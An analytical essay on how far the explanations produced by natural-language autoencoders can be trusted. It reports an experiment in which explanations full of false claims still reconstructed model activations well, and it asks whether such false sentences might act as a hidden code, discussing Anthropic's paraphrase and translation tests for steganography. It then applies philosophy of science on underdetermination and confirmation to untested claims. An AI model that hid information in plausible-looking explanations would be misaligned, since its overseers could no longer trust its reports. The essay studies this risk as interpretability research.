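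Claude mostly did as the prompt asked. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the advertisement had already listed four required materials, including glue and scissors. The snippet ended with the word "wheat", which Claude quoted correctly but gave an invented role. Claude quoted the ending correctly in almost every case, and some of its other statements were partly true.

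The researchers then ran both NLAs on 1,000 snippets held out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each one from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The researchers told it to give partial credit generously and to skip claims it could not check. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the snippet.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
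| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, reconstructions from the false text were much worse than those from the normal text. Training more than doubled the false-start NLA's FVE but raised its share of plausible claims by less than one percentage point. The normal NLA's FVE also improved, while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds. After training, the normal NLA made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the false-start NLA, but its FVE was only 0.02 higher. The researchers compared one run of each, so this difference may be due to chance.

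One test snippet about strength training broke off mid-word, after "exer". Both NLAs produced explanations that mentioned exercise and quoted "exer". The normal NLA's explanation described the text as marketing for rehabilitation equipment, which is partly right, and the other described it as being about a book, which is wrong. Most of the remaining details in both explanations were made up.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why text with so many false claims can score so well. One is that a few true elements account for most of the score. Earlier experiments had found that removing an NLA's last paragraph, which describes the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly affects it. The researchers also trained an NLA on only the last paragraphs of Claude's normal explanations, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 in a shorter run. If this is the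 reason, most of the false claims barely affect the score.

The other possibility is that the false claims follow a pattern. Claude may invent different falsehoods for different texts, and the reconstructor may learn which falsehoods go with which texts. The false claims would then help the reconstructor by working as a code. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trains on numbers that another model has chosen and picks up the other model's preference for a particular animal.

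The side experiment favors the first explanation, since an NLA that started from last paragraphs alone came within 0.03 of the normal score. But correctly quoting the last word can't fully explain the score, because Claude's false examples already did that and the FVE before reinforcement learning was only 0.33. Training must have added other useful information to the explanations or taught the reconstructor to extract more from them, and the increase in plausible claims was too small to account for much of the improvement. Deleting the false claims from the finished explanations would help to show whether they are a code or inert text, because deleting a code would lower the score far more.

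The experiment used a small, dated model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, whose NLA for the same model reached an FVE of 0.75. Also, a single model judged which claims were plausible. The resulting rates look low for explanations that tend to quote the last word correctly, so those quotes probably counted for little. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a much higher share of true claims, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The models and judges differ, but this comparison also gives no sign that a higher FVE means more accurate text.

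### What paraphrase and translation can rule out

Anthropic's own tests seem to count against a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote their NLAs' explanations without changing the meaning, for example by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They conclude that there is little evidence of steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.

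These tests would expose a code that depends on particular words or their order, but not one that depends on what the false sentences mean. "The fridge is empty" means the same in French, so a decoder that has learned to forecast an apple from it can do so in either language if it reads both. Text about the Portuguese fishing villages would also keep its meaning in translation. Anthropic's result therefore makes a code in the wording unlikely for its NLAs, but is compatible with active false claims. Those NLAs also started from ordinary summaries, so the tests don't show what happens when an NLA starts from false descriptions.

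Two other kinds of rewriting lowered the FVE substantially. One made the explanations coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed them to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, because both remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so if removing them loses information that the reconstructor used, some of that information may well have been in false sentences.

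### Duhem, Quine and van Fraassen

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing in the early 20th century, argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction always depends on further assumptions, including assumptions about the instruments. One of his examples is Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it would travel faster in water than in air, and physicists took Foucault's result to show that it travels slower. Duhem held that the result meant at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong, but did not reveal which one.

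The history of astronomy shows how hard the error can be to find. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and supposed there was an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Einstein's theory of gravity later gave the correct explanation.

A failed forecast in the kitchen leaves the same uncertainty. If the system forecasts an apple and the fridge is empty, the claim about the apple may be false, or the decoder may have misread a correct description. Inert claims raise a different problem, because no forecast fails. Duhem also recognized this problem. He argued that even if an experiment refuted the particle theory, that would not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia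 of Philosophy calls this contrastive underdetermination and compares it to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and infinitely many remain even after a new point rules out infinitely many others.

W. V. O. Quine, an American philosopher, extended the idea from the evidence people happen to have to all the evidence they could ever have. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) wrote that surely "there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that he asserted this without giving an independent argument. He excluded rivals that differ only in wording. For example, swapping "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics produces sentences that look false,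 but it doesn't produce a new theory. Bergström explains in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* that two theories count as rivals for Quine only if no reinterpretation of their sentences makes them logically equivalent.

The best-known example of such rivals comes from Bas van Fraassen, who discussed Newton's account of absolute and relative motion in *To Save the Phenomena* (1976) and returned to it in a book, *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest. Suppose instead that everything in it also moves at a constant velocity v. If xᵢ(t) is the position of body i at time t in Newton's version, its position in the other version is

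yᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) + vt.

The term vt cancels when one position is subtracted from another, so yᵢ − yⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ, and all distances between bodies stay the same. Accelerations also stay the same, because vt only adds a constant to each velocity. Newton's law of gravity relates accelerations to masses and distances, so it holds in both versions. Every observation of how one body moves relative to another is therefore the same for any choice of v. A claim about the absolute velocity of the universe doesn't change the predicted result of any possible test, and it has infinitely many rivals, one for each other value of v.

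Agreement on every possible test is a strong requirement. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* points out that two theories with all the same observational consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims. Similarly, if a decoder reads descriptions literally, two descriptions that give the same forecasts on every test must agree about the apple even while the fridge is closed, though they may still disagree about the cellar.

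Theories that make the same predictions may also differ in how well the data support them. Bergström imagines adding an axiom about infinite sets to general relativity and the assumptions that physicists use with it. The axiom plays no part in any prediction, so the longer theory predicts the same things as the shorter one, but he thinks the shorter theory explains the data better. If he is right, observations that support the shorter theory support the longer one less or not at all. The underdetermination argument shows that a score based on forecasts cannot distinguish between descriptions that make the same predictions, but it leaves open whether something else can.

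### New instruments and background knowledge

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued against the idea that rival theories could make the same predictions forever. They started from three points that most philosophers accept. What people can observe depends on their instruments, a theory makes predictions only when combined with background assumptions, and those assumptions change as knowledge grows. So two theories that now make the same predictions may later make different ones.

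The claim about the silver coin becomes active once the tests are long enough. Background knowledge can also make a claim active, without any new test. Suppose that shaking a chest with a coin in it makes a rattle. Without this knowledge, a decoder's forecast for "shake chest" doesn't depend on the claim about the coin. Once the decoder has learned it, the forecast does depend on the claim, so the claim is active. Each time one of ten independent inert claims becomes active, the number of equally good descriptions halves, from 1,024 to 512 and so on.

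The objection has much less force for the bicycle, because the text game's program fixes what each command can reveal. No better instrument will get a player into the walled-up cellar unless someone rewrites the game. Outside games, nobody can be so sure that a fact will stay out of reach, so Laudan and Leplin have a stronger case there. A standard reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory doesn't need to have the same rival every time. The problem persists as long as each theory has some rival whenever people have to decide whether to believe it. An encoder can always write about something that the current tests don't reach, so state descriptions will rarely run out of rivals.

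Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same predictions can differ in how well the evidence supports them. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, describes their example of continental drift. The theory implies that both the climate of each region and the magnetic alignment of its rocks have changed. Magnetic measurements of old rocks support the theory and therefore also support the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

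Evidence from other games could similarly support the claim about the coin. If players have opened hundreds of locked chests in other games by the same designer and always found a silver coin, they have good reason to expect one here. The score for this game doesn't reflect that evidence, because descriptions with and without the coin get the same score until someone opens the chest. The claim about the bicycle would need similar evidence from cellars that players could enter, and some reason to think that walled-up cellars are like them.

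### Rivals that are too easy to build

Many philosophers won't give up a successful theory merely because it might have a rival. They want to see the rival first. A rival to a state description is easy to produce, for example by changing "a red bicycle" to "no red bicycle". *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) treats it as grounds for suspicion when a rival is this easy to produce.

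Norton argues that proving two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences, and that in any useful theory this description will rely on the theory's central concepts. A short proof is therefore likely to succeed only if the two theories have very similar structures. If one theory contains something extra, the observations don't require it, because the other theory has the same observable consequences without it. The extra part may then correspond to nothing in the world, in which case the two are versions of a single theory. Norton presents this as a serious possibility in every such case, not a certainty.

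Absolute velocity fits his argument well. Newton's laws hold equally at every constant velocity, and physicists now regard absolute rest as a fiction. A state description could contain a similar claim, such as that the house and everything in and around it are drifting north at a constant speed.

The bicycle fits Norton's argument less well, because the game's program records what is in the cellar and only one of the two descriptions matches that record. His argument still makes the sentence about the bicycle a candidate for removal, since the proof that it makes no difference to the predictions takes one line and the descriptions differ in a single word. A closer parallel from physics is a universe whose overall shape a single observer could never determine, even by living forever, because light from most of it would never arrive. Norton lists this example but considers it highly contrived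 and is less sure what to make of it.

Norton has a separate answer to rivals that deny what their predictions depend on. A theory on which God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with fossils, can predict which fossils there should be only by using ordinary geology, yet it denies the past that geology describes. Norton argues that the fossils are evidence for that past and not for the date 4004 BC. The reversed claim about the fridge is open to a similar objection. The description states that the fridge is empty, but the decoder forecasts what a player would see if there were an apple in it. When the player sees the apple, that is evidence against the description, however well its predictions score. This answer works against false claims that are used in forecasting, provided the reader knows what the code stands for. It doesn't help with the cellar, because nothing inside it contributes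 to a forecast.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, look for a position between Norton's and that of Laudan and Leplin. They compare standard physics with standard physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage. If someone later invented a dragon detector, the two theories would turn out to have been different all along, even though the dragon seems like surplus now. They conclude that no rule settles such cases in advance, but it helps to ask whether there is reason to expect future observations to distinguish the theories, and whether the extra part is useful in developing the theory. Before anyone had detected a neutrino, physicists could reasonably expect that better equipment would do so, whereas detecting absolute velocity would take an instrument that works in an entirely new way.

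The coin is like the neutrino, because longer sequences of ordinary commands will reach it. The bicycle is partly like absolute velocity, because no sequence of existing commands will reveal it. But the bicycle is also an ordinary object, and if the designer put a door in the cellar wall, a player would see at once whether the bicycle was there.

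## Whether a claim that no prediction tests can still be false

The underdetermination argument assumes that "the cellar holds a red bicycle" and "the cellar holds no red bicycle" contradict each other. Some philosophers would deny this. They argue that two descriptions differ only in wording if they lead to the same predictions, so there is no false claim. In *Empiricist criteria of cognitive significance* (reprinted 1976), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel connects this idea to a maxim of the pragmatists, that two sentences differ in meaning only if they lead people to expect different experiences.

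The logical positivists, philosophers centered on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, tried to turn this idea into an exact test. They wanted to show that much of traditional metaphysics was meaningless, and so neither true nor false. If their test had worked and the sentence about the bicycle had failed it, there would be no problem of inert falsehoods.

### Ayer's two criteria

The philosopher A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) is the best-known attempt to define a test of whether a sentence is meaningful in terms of observation. Strict versions of the test excluded too much. One version requires a sentence to follow from a finite number of observations, which would make "all men are mortal" meaningless because nobody can check every man. Another requires that observations be able to refute the sentence. "There is at least one red swan" would then be meaningless, because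 no finite search rules out a red swan somewhere else.

Ayer therefore proposed a weaker criterion, as *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) explains. A sentence S is meaningful if there are other premises P such that S and P together entail an observation sentence that P alone does not entail. An observation sentence reports something a person could perceive, such as "this apple is red". The criterion resembles a deletion test, since it depends on whether removing S also removes a prediction.

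But Ayer put no limits on the premises, and Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every sentence therefore passes Ayer's test. Take "the Absolute is lazy" as S and "if the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red" as P. Together they entail that the apple is red, and P alone does not. Anyone can write such a conditional for any sentence.

In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted the premises. A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if it and some observation sentences together entail another observation sentence that those sentences don't entail alone. It is indirectly verifiable if it and some other premises together entail an observation sentence that those premises don't entail alone. Each of those premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. Berlin's conditional meets none of these conditions, so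 Ayer could exclude it.

### Church's refutation

The American logician Alonzo Church showed in a 1949 review that the new criterion also lets everything through. His proof needs three observation sentences, none of which entails another. Let p be "the oven is on", q "the lamp is lit" and r "the floor is wet", and let s be any sentence whatever. Church combined them into

(¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬s).

If s is the claim about the bicycle, this compound means that either the oven is off and the lamp is lit, or the floor is wet and the cellar holds no red bicycle. The proof has three steps.

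1. Add p to the compound. The oven is on, so the first half is false and the second half must be true, which means that the floor is wet. Since p alone doesn't entail this, the compound is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
2. Add s instead. Now the second half is false, so the first half must be true and the lamp is lit. If the compound alone doesn't entail q, then s has helped an allowed premise to entail a new observation sentence, so s is indirectly verifiable.
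3. Suppose that the compound alone does entail q. Then each half must entail q, including r ∧ ¬s. But r doesn't entail q by itself, so ¬s together with r entails a new observation sentence, and ¬s is directly verifiable.

Therefore, either s or its denial meets the criterion. The positivists agreed that a sentence is meaningful if its denial is, so every sentence is meaningful by this criterion, including the one about the lazy Absolute. Step 2 is enough for the bicycle example, because the floor could be wet and the cellar empty while the lamp is off.

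Both refutations make a sentence look tested by using another sentence to link it to an observation. An encoder could do the same by replacing "the fridge holds an apple" with two sentences, "the cellar holds a red bicycle" and "if the cellar holds a red bicycle, the fridge holds an apple". A decoder that reasons correctly from these will forecast an apple in the fridge. Deleting the first sentence removes the forecast, so a deletion test marks that sentence as active. But the forecast succeeds because the fridge does hold an apple, so its success is no evidence about what the cellar holds.

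Gemes, in *Logical Content and Empirical Significance*, proposes a way to undo the trick. His example is a theory with two axioms, "the Nothing nothings" and "Sydney has a harbor bridge". Replacing the second with "if the Nothing nothings, Sydney has a harbor bridge" gives a logically equivalent theory in which the first axiom seems necessary for deriving that Sydney has a harbor bridge. Gemes rules out the conditional axiom because the theory entails a stronger claim, that Sydney has a harbor bridge, which uses only components already in that axiom. He requires a theory to be stated without such weakened axioms before anyone asks which of its parts matter. By the same rule, the encoder's conditional has to become "the fridge holds an apple" again, and a deletion test will then show that the sentence about the bicycle is inert. This works for descriptions that people can translate into logic,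 but it would not reveal a code that only the decoder understands.

### Isolated sentences

Hempel (1950), in an essay reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, concluded that it was useless to keep looking for a criterion of this kind for single sentences. A year later he turned to whole systems of sentences. Lu's *Handout of Hempel's "Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance"* gives his definition of an isolated sentence as one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes, and that can be omitted from a theory without changing what the theory explains or predicts about observable things. An inert claim is nearly the same, but it is defined by its lack of effect on a particular decoder's forecasts rather than on what the theory logically entails.

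The next step was to call a theory meaningful only if it has no isolated sentences. Hempel rejected this because a sentence can be isolated in one theory and useful in another. Suppose a game with magic rings includes the rules "if the player dips a ring in water, the ring is enchanted exactly when it glows" and "if the player holds a ring over a flame, the ring is enchanted exactly when it stays cold". Nobody can observe enchantment directly, so neither rule predicts anything by itself. Together, they predict that a ring that glows in water will stay cold over a flame. Striking out either rule as meaningless would lose that prediction.

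Hempel concluded that significance belongs to systems of sentences and comes in degrees. This undermines the attempt to dissolve the problem, because we can't call a sentence meaningless merely because deleting it from one description changes no predictions.

### Carnap's repair and its critics

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, tried again in 1956. He tested terms instead of sentences and fixed the theory in advance, including the rules that connect its terms to observations, so that nobody could add a convenient link later. A theoretical term M passes if some sentence about M, together with the theory, entails an observation sentence that doesn't follow without the sentence about M. The argument may also use a sentence containing other theoretical terms, but only if those terms have already passed.

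*Carnap on Empirical Significance* (Lutz, 2014) shows that this last allowance makes the criterion too generous, using a formal example that also works for rings. Suppose the theory contains two rules: every ring that glows is enchanted, and every enchanted ring that doesn't glow is fated. "Enchanted" passes, because a ring that isn't enchanted can't glow. "Fated" then passes too, because a ring that is enchanted but not fated must glow. Yet we can't learn anything about which rings are fated by observing which ones glow. The enchanted rings could always be exactly the ones that glow, in which case the second rule applies to none of them.

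Kaplan (1975) raised two further objections in *Significance and Analyticity*. Adding only definitions to a theory can make its idle terms pass Carnap's criterion, because a definition can link an idle term to an observation much as Berlin's conditional did. The criterion can also be too strict. Suppose a theory's only rule is that enchanted rings glow. "Enchanted" passes, because calling a ring enchanted predicts that it glows. Replacing "enchanted" with "charmed and sealed" leaves the theory's predictions unchanged, but both new terms fail. Calling a ring only charmed or only sealed predicts nothing, so neither term can pass first and support the other.

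Lutz nevertheless argues that Carnap eventually succeeded with a different method. It takes everything a theory asserts and replaces each theoretical term with "some property". For example, "the ring is enchanted, and enchanted rings glow in water" becomes "there is some property that the ring has, and everything with that property glows in water". The result, called a Ramsey sentence, entails exactly the same observation sentences as the original. Carnap treated "if the Ramsey sentence is true, then the original is true" as a convention about how to use the theoretical words, which leaves the Ramsey sentence as the whole factual content of the original. "The Absolute is perfect" becomes "something has some property", which is trivially true, so it makes no claim about the world.

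This restatement survives the earlier objections, at least for logical deduction, but it doesn't help with the cellar example. "Red" and "bicycle" already stand for things people can see, so there are no terms to replace, and the Ramsey sentence is the same as the original claim. By Carnap's best criterion, the sentence about the bicycle has factual content.

More recently, Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, argues for a version that uses probability instead of deduction. On this version, a sentence is meaningful if evidence could raise or lower its probability. Whether a sentence passes depends on the language and the choice of probabilities. The claim that there is a red bicycle in the cellar would pass on any ordinary choice, since a delivery note for a red bicycle would make the claim more likely.

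### Van Fraassen's alternative

Bas van Fraassen also thinks that observation has a special place in science, but in *The Scientific Image* he holds that a theory's claims about unobservable things are meaningful and literally true or false. Someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. They can therefore use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Van Fraassen calls this position constructive empiricism, and Lutz's *Generalizing empirical adequacy I* describes empirical adequacy as its central concept.

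Van Fraassen's standard requires much more of a state description than accurate forecasts, so it doesn't justify accepting a description for its forecasts and suspending judgment about the rest. For him, a thing is observable if a person in the right place could perceive it unaided, and an empirically adequate theory has to be right about all such things, whether or not anyone ever looks. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut who went there could see them. A bicycle in a cellar is also observable, so a description that falsely puts one there is not empirically adequate, even if every forecast from it is correct.

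A stricter reader could believe only the forecasts that the tests cover. This reader would avoid being misled by the claim about the bicycle, but would also ignore the true claim about the coin and learn nothing from the text beyond the forecasts.

### What "untestable" means for the coin and the bicycle

No test has yet checked the claim about the silver coin, but longer tests will. Ayer discussed a similar claim, that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there in 1936, but he knew what observation would show whether the claim was true, so he considered it meaningful.

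The system can't check for the bicycle through its own actions, but someone else could. If the kitchen were in a real house and the system controlled a robot that could open doors but not break through walls, a builder with a hammer could still find out what is in the cellar. In the text game, the designer could find out by reading the program's files.

The positivists would have agreed that the claim about the bicycle is true or false. In the 1950 essay, Hempel says the claim that a certain dinosaur in a New York museum had a blue tongue is an observation sentence, because people can see whether a tongue is blue, as a chow's is, even though nobody will ever see the dinosaur's. He adds that verifiability requires only that someone can describe the evidence, even if nobody has the technical means to get it.

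One of Ayer's formulations could suggest a different answer. As quoted in *Logical Positivism and Meaning*, he calls a sentence a pseudo-proposition for a given person if its truth and its falsehood are both compatible with any future experience that person might have. If we read this narrowly and treat the robot as the person, the sentence about the bicycle would be meaningless for the robot but still meaningful for the builder and anyone else who might read the description.

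Nobody can test some other claims, such as the claim that the house and everything around it are drifting north at a constant speed. Gemes mentions another example, a favorite of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that everything doubles in size every ten minutes. If rulers and eyes grow at the same rate, and the laws of nature change to match, nobody will notice. Here the sentence and its denial plausibly don't really disagree, though van Fraassen would still call one of them false.

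The reply that there is nothing to be wrong about therefore works, at best, for claims that nobody could ever check. Most claims an encoder is likely to invent about a kitchen concern ordinary things such as fruit, keys and furniture. A deletion test with short action sequences can't distinguish between the claims about the coin, the bicycle and the drifting house, so someone has to consider what each sentence is about and who could check it.

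An NLA's claims about what a model was thinking are harder to classify. If another experiment on the same network could confirm or refute such a claim, the claim is like the one about the bicycle, even though the NLA's own score never tests it. If nobody can say what evidence would count for or against it, the positivists' doubt is reasonable.

### Whether an inert falsehood does any harm

A more practical reply accepts that the claim about the bicycle is false but denies that this matters. For some systems the reply is correct. Suppose a program assigns a value U(o) to each observation and chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

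V(a) = Σₒ q(o | d, a) U(o),

where q(o | d, a) is the decoder's forecast from the description d, as before. If reversing a claim leaves every forecast unchanged, it leaves V(a) unchanged for every action, and the program makes the same choice. The false sentence costs it nothing.

The argument holds only if the description affects the program solely through the tested forecasts. Agents such as Agent-BRACE and ABBEL choose their actions directly from a written belief, so a sentence that changes no forecast could still change what they do. People also read the whole text and can take actions that the system can't.

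Suppose the owner of the house reads in the robot's description that there is a red bicycle in the cellar. The bicycle is worth $1,000 to the owner, and a builder would charge $600 to open and reseal the wall, so hiring the builder is worthwhile if the chance of finding the bicycle is above 60%. The owner trusts the description because the robot's forecasts have been right for months, and hires the builder. But the forecasts would have been just as accurate without the bicycle. In the NLA explanations for Claude Opus 4.6, claims about details were true only 24% of the time. If claims like the one about the bicycle were true equally often, the bicycle would be worth $240 on average, and the owner would lose an average of $360 by hiring the builder.

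A false statement that something is absent can be worse. If the description falsely states that there are no electric cables behind the cellar wall, and the robot never touches the wiring, the statement may not affect the result of any test, but a builder who relies on it could be electrocuted.

In the business simulation CEO-Bench, a manager who read that the company's service was slow to respond might spend the development budget on speeding it up, even if it was already fast. The score doesn't include latency, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

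The owner could avoid the loss by running a deletion test first and treating any inert claim as unchecked. Because true claims can also be inert, the test would only identify which sentences need other evidence. Without that evidence, the claim about the bicycle isn't tested until the builder uses the hammer, and the owner bears the loss. Unless someone adds the result to the training data, the encoder can go on writing the same sentence.

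## Whether correct predictions support the untested parts of a description

The owner who hired the builder believed the sentence about the bicycle because the robot's forecasts had been right for months. The owner might argue that correct forecasts support the whole description, and so every sentence in it. This argument fails, for reasons philosophers of science have worked out in detail. A better argument is that the forecasts show that the encoder is reliable whatever it writes about, but this depends on how the tested claims compare with the untested ones.

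### Tacking by conjunction

On the hypothetico-deductive account, evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis correctly predicts it. More exactly, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, relative to background knowledge K, if H and K are consistent and together entail E, but K alone does not entail E (Sprenger 2020, *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*).

Suppose the player opens the fridge and sees an apple, and let K be the claim that anyone who opens the fridge sees what it holds. "The fridge holds an apple" meets all three conditions. So does "the fridge holds an apple and the cellar holds a red bicycle", because adding a premise never stops a conclusion from following. Seeing the apple therefore confirms the combined description. Philosophers call this tacking by conjunction. In Sprenger's example, astronomers saw the sun bend starlight during the 1919 eclipse, as general relativity predicts.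 On this account, their observation also confirmed the combined claim that general relativity is true and the moon is made of green cheese.

Confirming the pair is not yet confirming the bicycle, which takes a further principle. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, examined three candidates:

1. The entailment condition: evidence confirms whatever it entails.
2. The special consequence condition: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it.
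3. The converse consequence condition: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis, meaning any that entails it.

Together, the three conditions let any report confirm any claim, though each sounds reasonable alone. The report "the fridge holds an apple" entails itself, so it confirms itself. The apple-and-bicycle pair entails the report, so the report confirms the pair by the converse condition. The pair also entails the bicycle claim, so the report confirms that claim too. Hempel made this argument with a report about a raven and Hooke's law of springs, and rejected the converse condition.

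*The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation* (1999) proves that the entailment and converse consequence conditions lead to this result without the third condition. The report about the apple entails "the fridge holds an apple or the cellar holds a bicycle", so it confirms that sentence. The claim about the bicycle entails the same sentence, so the report confirms that claim too.

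The converse condition is appealing because scientists often reason in a similar way, as when they count evidence for Galileo's law of falling bodies as evidence for Newton's stronger law of gravity. Hempel replied that Galileo's law is essentially a special case of Newton's, which is not how the claims about the apple and the bicycle are related.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains that the hypothetico-deductive account gives up the special consequence condition. Supporters of the account can therefore accept that the apple confirms the pair and deny that it confirms the bicycle. But support for a description then means very little, because it doesn't extend even to uncontroversial consequences. For example, seeing an apple would not confirm that the fridge holds some fruit, because "some fruit" does not entail an apple.

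Hempel's account keeps the special consequence condition and drops the converse consequence condition. Evidence confirms a general law if it entails what the law implies about the objects in the report. An opened fridge with an apple in it confirms "every fridge holds an apple". This account avoids ordinary tacking but allows a similar problem. Suppose the law is "every container that the player opens holds an apple, and every container that the player leaves closed holds a bicycle". For the opened fridge, this law implies only that it holds an apple, so the evidence confirms the law. By the special consequence condition, the evidence also confirms that the cellar holds a bicycle if the player never opens it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the original puzzle. In the encyclopedia's version, a black raven seen today confirms that any raven first examined after 2061 will be white.

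Hempel's account is also too strict, because it doesn't let evidence confirm a hypothesis stated in entirely different terms. On his account, spots on a telescope image could never support Newton's law of gravity. In 1980, the American philosopher Clark Glymour proposed fixing this by combining the evidence with other parts of the theory to derive an instance of the hypothesis.

A ring glows in water and stays cold over a flame. Under the water rule, the glow implies that the ring is enchanted. An enchanted ring that stays cold over a flame is an instance of the flame rule, so the evidence confirms the flame rule relative to the water rule. In the kitchen description, no sentence makes the apple evidence of a bicycle, so the claim about the bicycle gains no support.

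On Glymour's account, a correct prediction thus supports particular sentences, which is what a reader of a state description needs. But which sentences it supports depends on the helping assumptions in the description. If the encoder adds "every house with an apple in its fridge has a red bicycle in its cellar", finding an apple in a house's fridge confirms, relative to that rule, that there is a red bicycle in its cellar, even though nobody has tested the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics found similar difficulties in Glymour's account and the hypothetico-deductive one, partly because both rely on such assumptions.

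### What happens to the probabilities

Bayesians describe belief with probabilities and say that evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability. Let A be the claim that the fridge holds an apple and B the claim that the cellar holds a red bicycle. The evidence E is a thud when the player types "shake fridge". Suppose that P(A) is 0.5, that a thud has a probability of 0.9 if there is an apple and 0.1 if there isn't, and that B has a probability of 0.3 either way.

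The overall probability of a thud is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.

The bicycle makes no difference to the thud once it is settled whether there is an apple, so P(E | A, B) = P(E | A). It follows that

P(B | A, E) = P(E | A, B) × P(B | A) / P(E | A) = P(B | A).

If there is an apple, the thud leaves the probability that there is a bicycle at 0.3. The same reasoning applies if there is no apple. The table shows all four possibilities.

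| | Before the thud | After the thud |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and bicycle | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Apple, no bicycle | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| No apple, bicycle | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| No apple, no bicycle | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The thud confirms the apple and the bicycle together, since it raises their joint probability from 0.15 to 0.27. But the probability of the bicycle is the sum of the two rows that include one, 0.27 + 0.03, which is still 0.30. The pair became more probable only because the apple did, and the thud also confirms "apple, no bicycle" by the same factor of 1.8. A second, independent thud would raise the probability of the apple to 0.99 and that of the pair to 0.296. No number of thuds can raise the pair's probability above 0.30, because a pair of claims is never more probable than either claim alone, and the bicycle stays at 0.30.

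The result changes if the two claims are connected. Suppose occupied houses tend to have both apples and bicycles, so that the probability of a bicycle is 0.6 if there is an apple and 0.2 if there isn't. Before the thud, the probability of a bicycle is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The thud raises the probability of an apple from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a bicycle becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The thud supports the bicycle only through the apple, so for someone who already knew there was an apple, the probability of a bicycle would be 0.6 with or without the thud. The figures 0.6 and 0.2 must also come from a source other than the thud.

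Evidence for one sentence can also make another less likely. Suppose a bicycle has a probability of 0.2 if there is an apple and 0.6 if there isn't. The thud then lowers the probability of a bicycle from 0.4 to 0.24, but raises the probability of both an apple and a bicycle from 0.10 to 0.18. The same evidence can therefore support a description as a whole and count against one of its sentences.

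Evidence can make each of two claims less likely while making it more likely that both are true. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009) proved that this is possible in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that two kitchen drawers both hold a knife, a 35% chance that only the left one does, a 35% chance that only the right one does, and a 20% chance that neither does. The player then learns that either both drawers hold a knife or neither does. The probability of a knife in the left drawer falls from 45% to about 33%, as does the probability of a knife in the right drawer, but the probability that both hold one rises from 10% to about 33%.

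### Parameters that data cannot identify

Statisticians call a parameter unidentified if different values of it give the data exactly the same probability. The numbers of coins in the purse and the pocket are an example, because the game prints only their total. Suppose that each may hold from zero to five coins and that all 36 combinations are equally likely. If the game prints a total of five, six combinations remain. The probability that the purse holds four coins is still 1/6, as is the probability that the pocket holds one. But the probability of the description "four in the purse and one in the pocket" has risen from 1/36 to 1/6. If the purse actually holds three coins and the pocket two, that description is false, but it has become six times as probable because it predicted the total correctly, and repeating the command will never lower its probability.

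The statistician Joseph Kadane argued in the 1970s that identification depends only on how probable each value makes the data, so a Bayesian faces the same limit as anyone else. If two values make the data equally probable, Bayes' theorem multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them doesn't change. The 1,024 descriptions of the sealed rooms all make the data equally probable, so a description that starts out twice as probable as another stays twice as probable, however many forecasts succeed.

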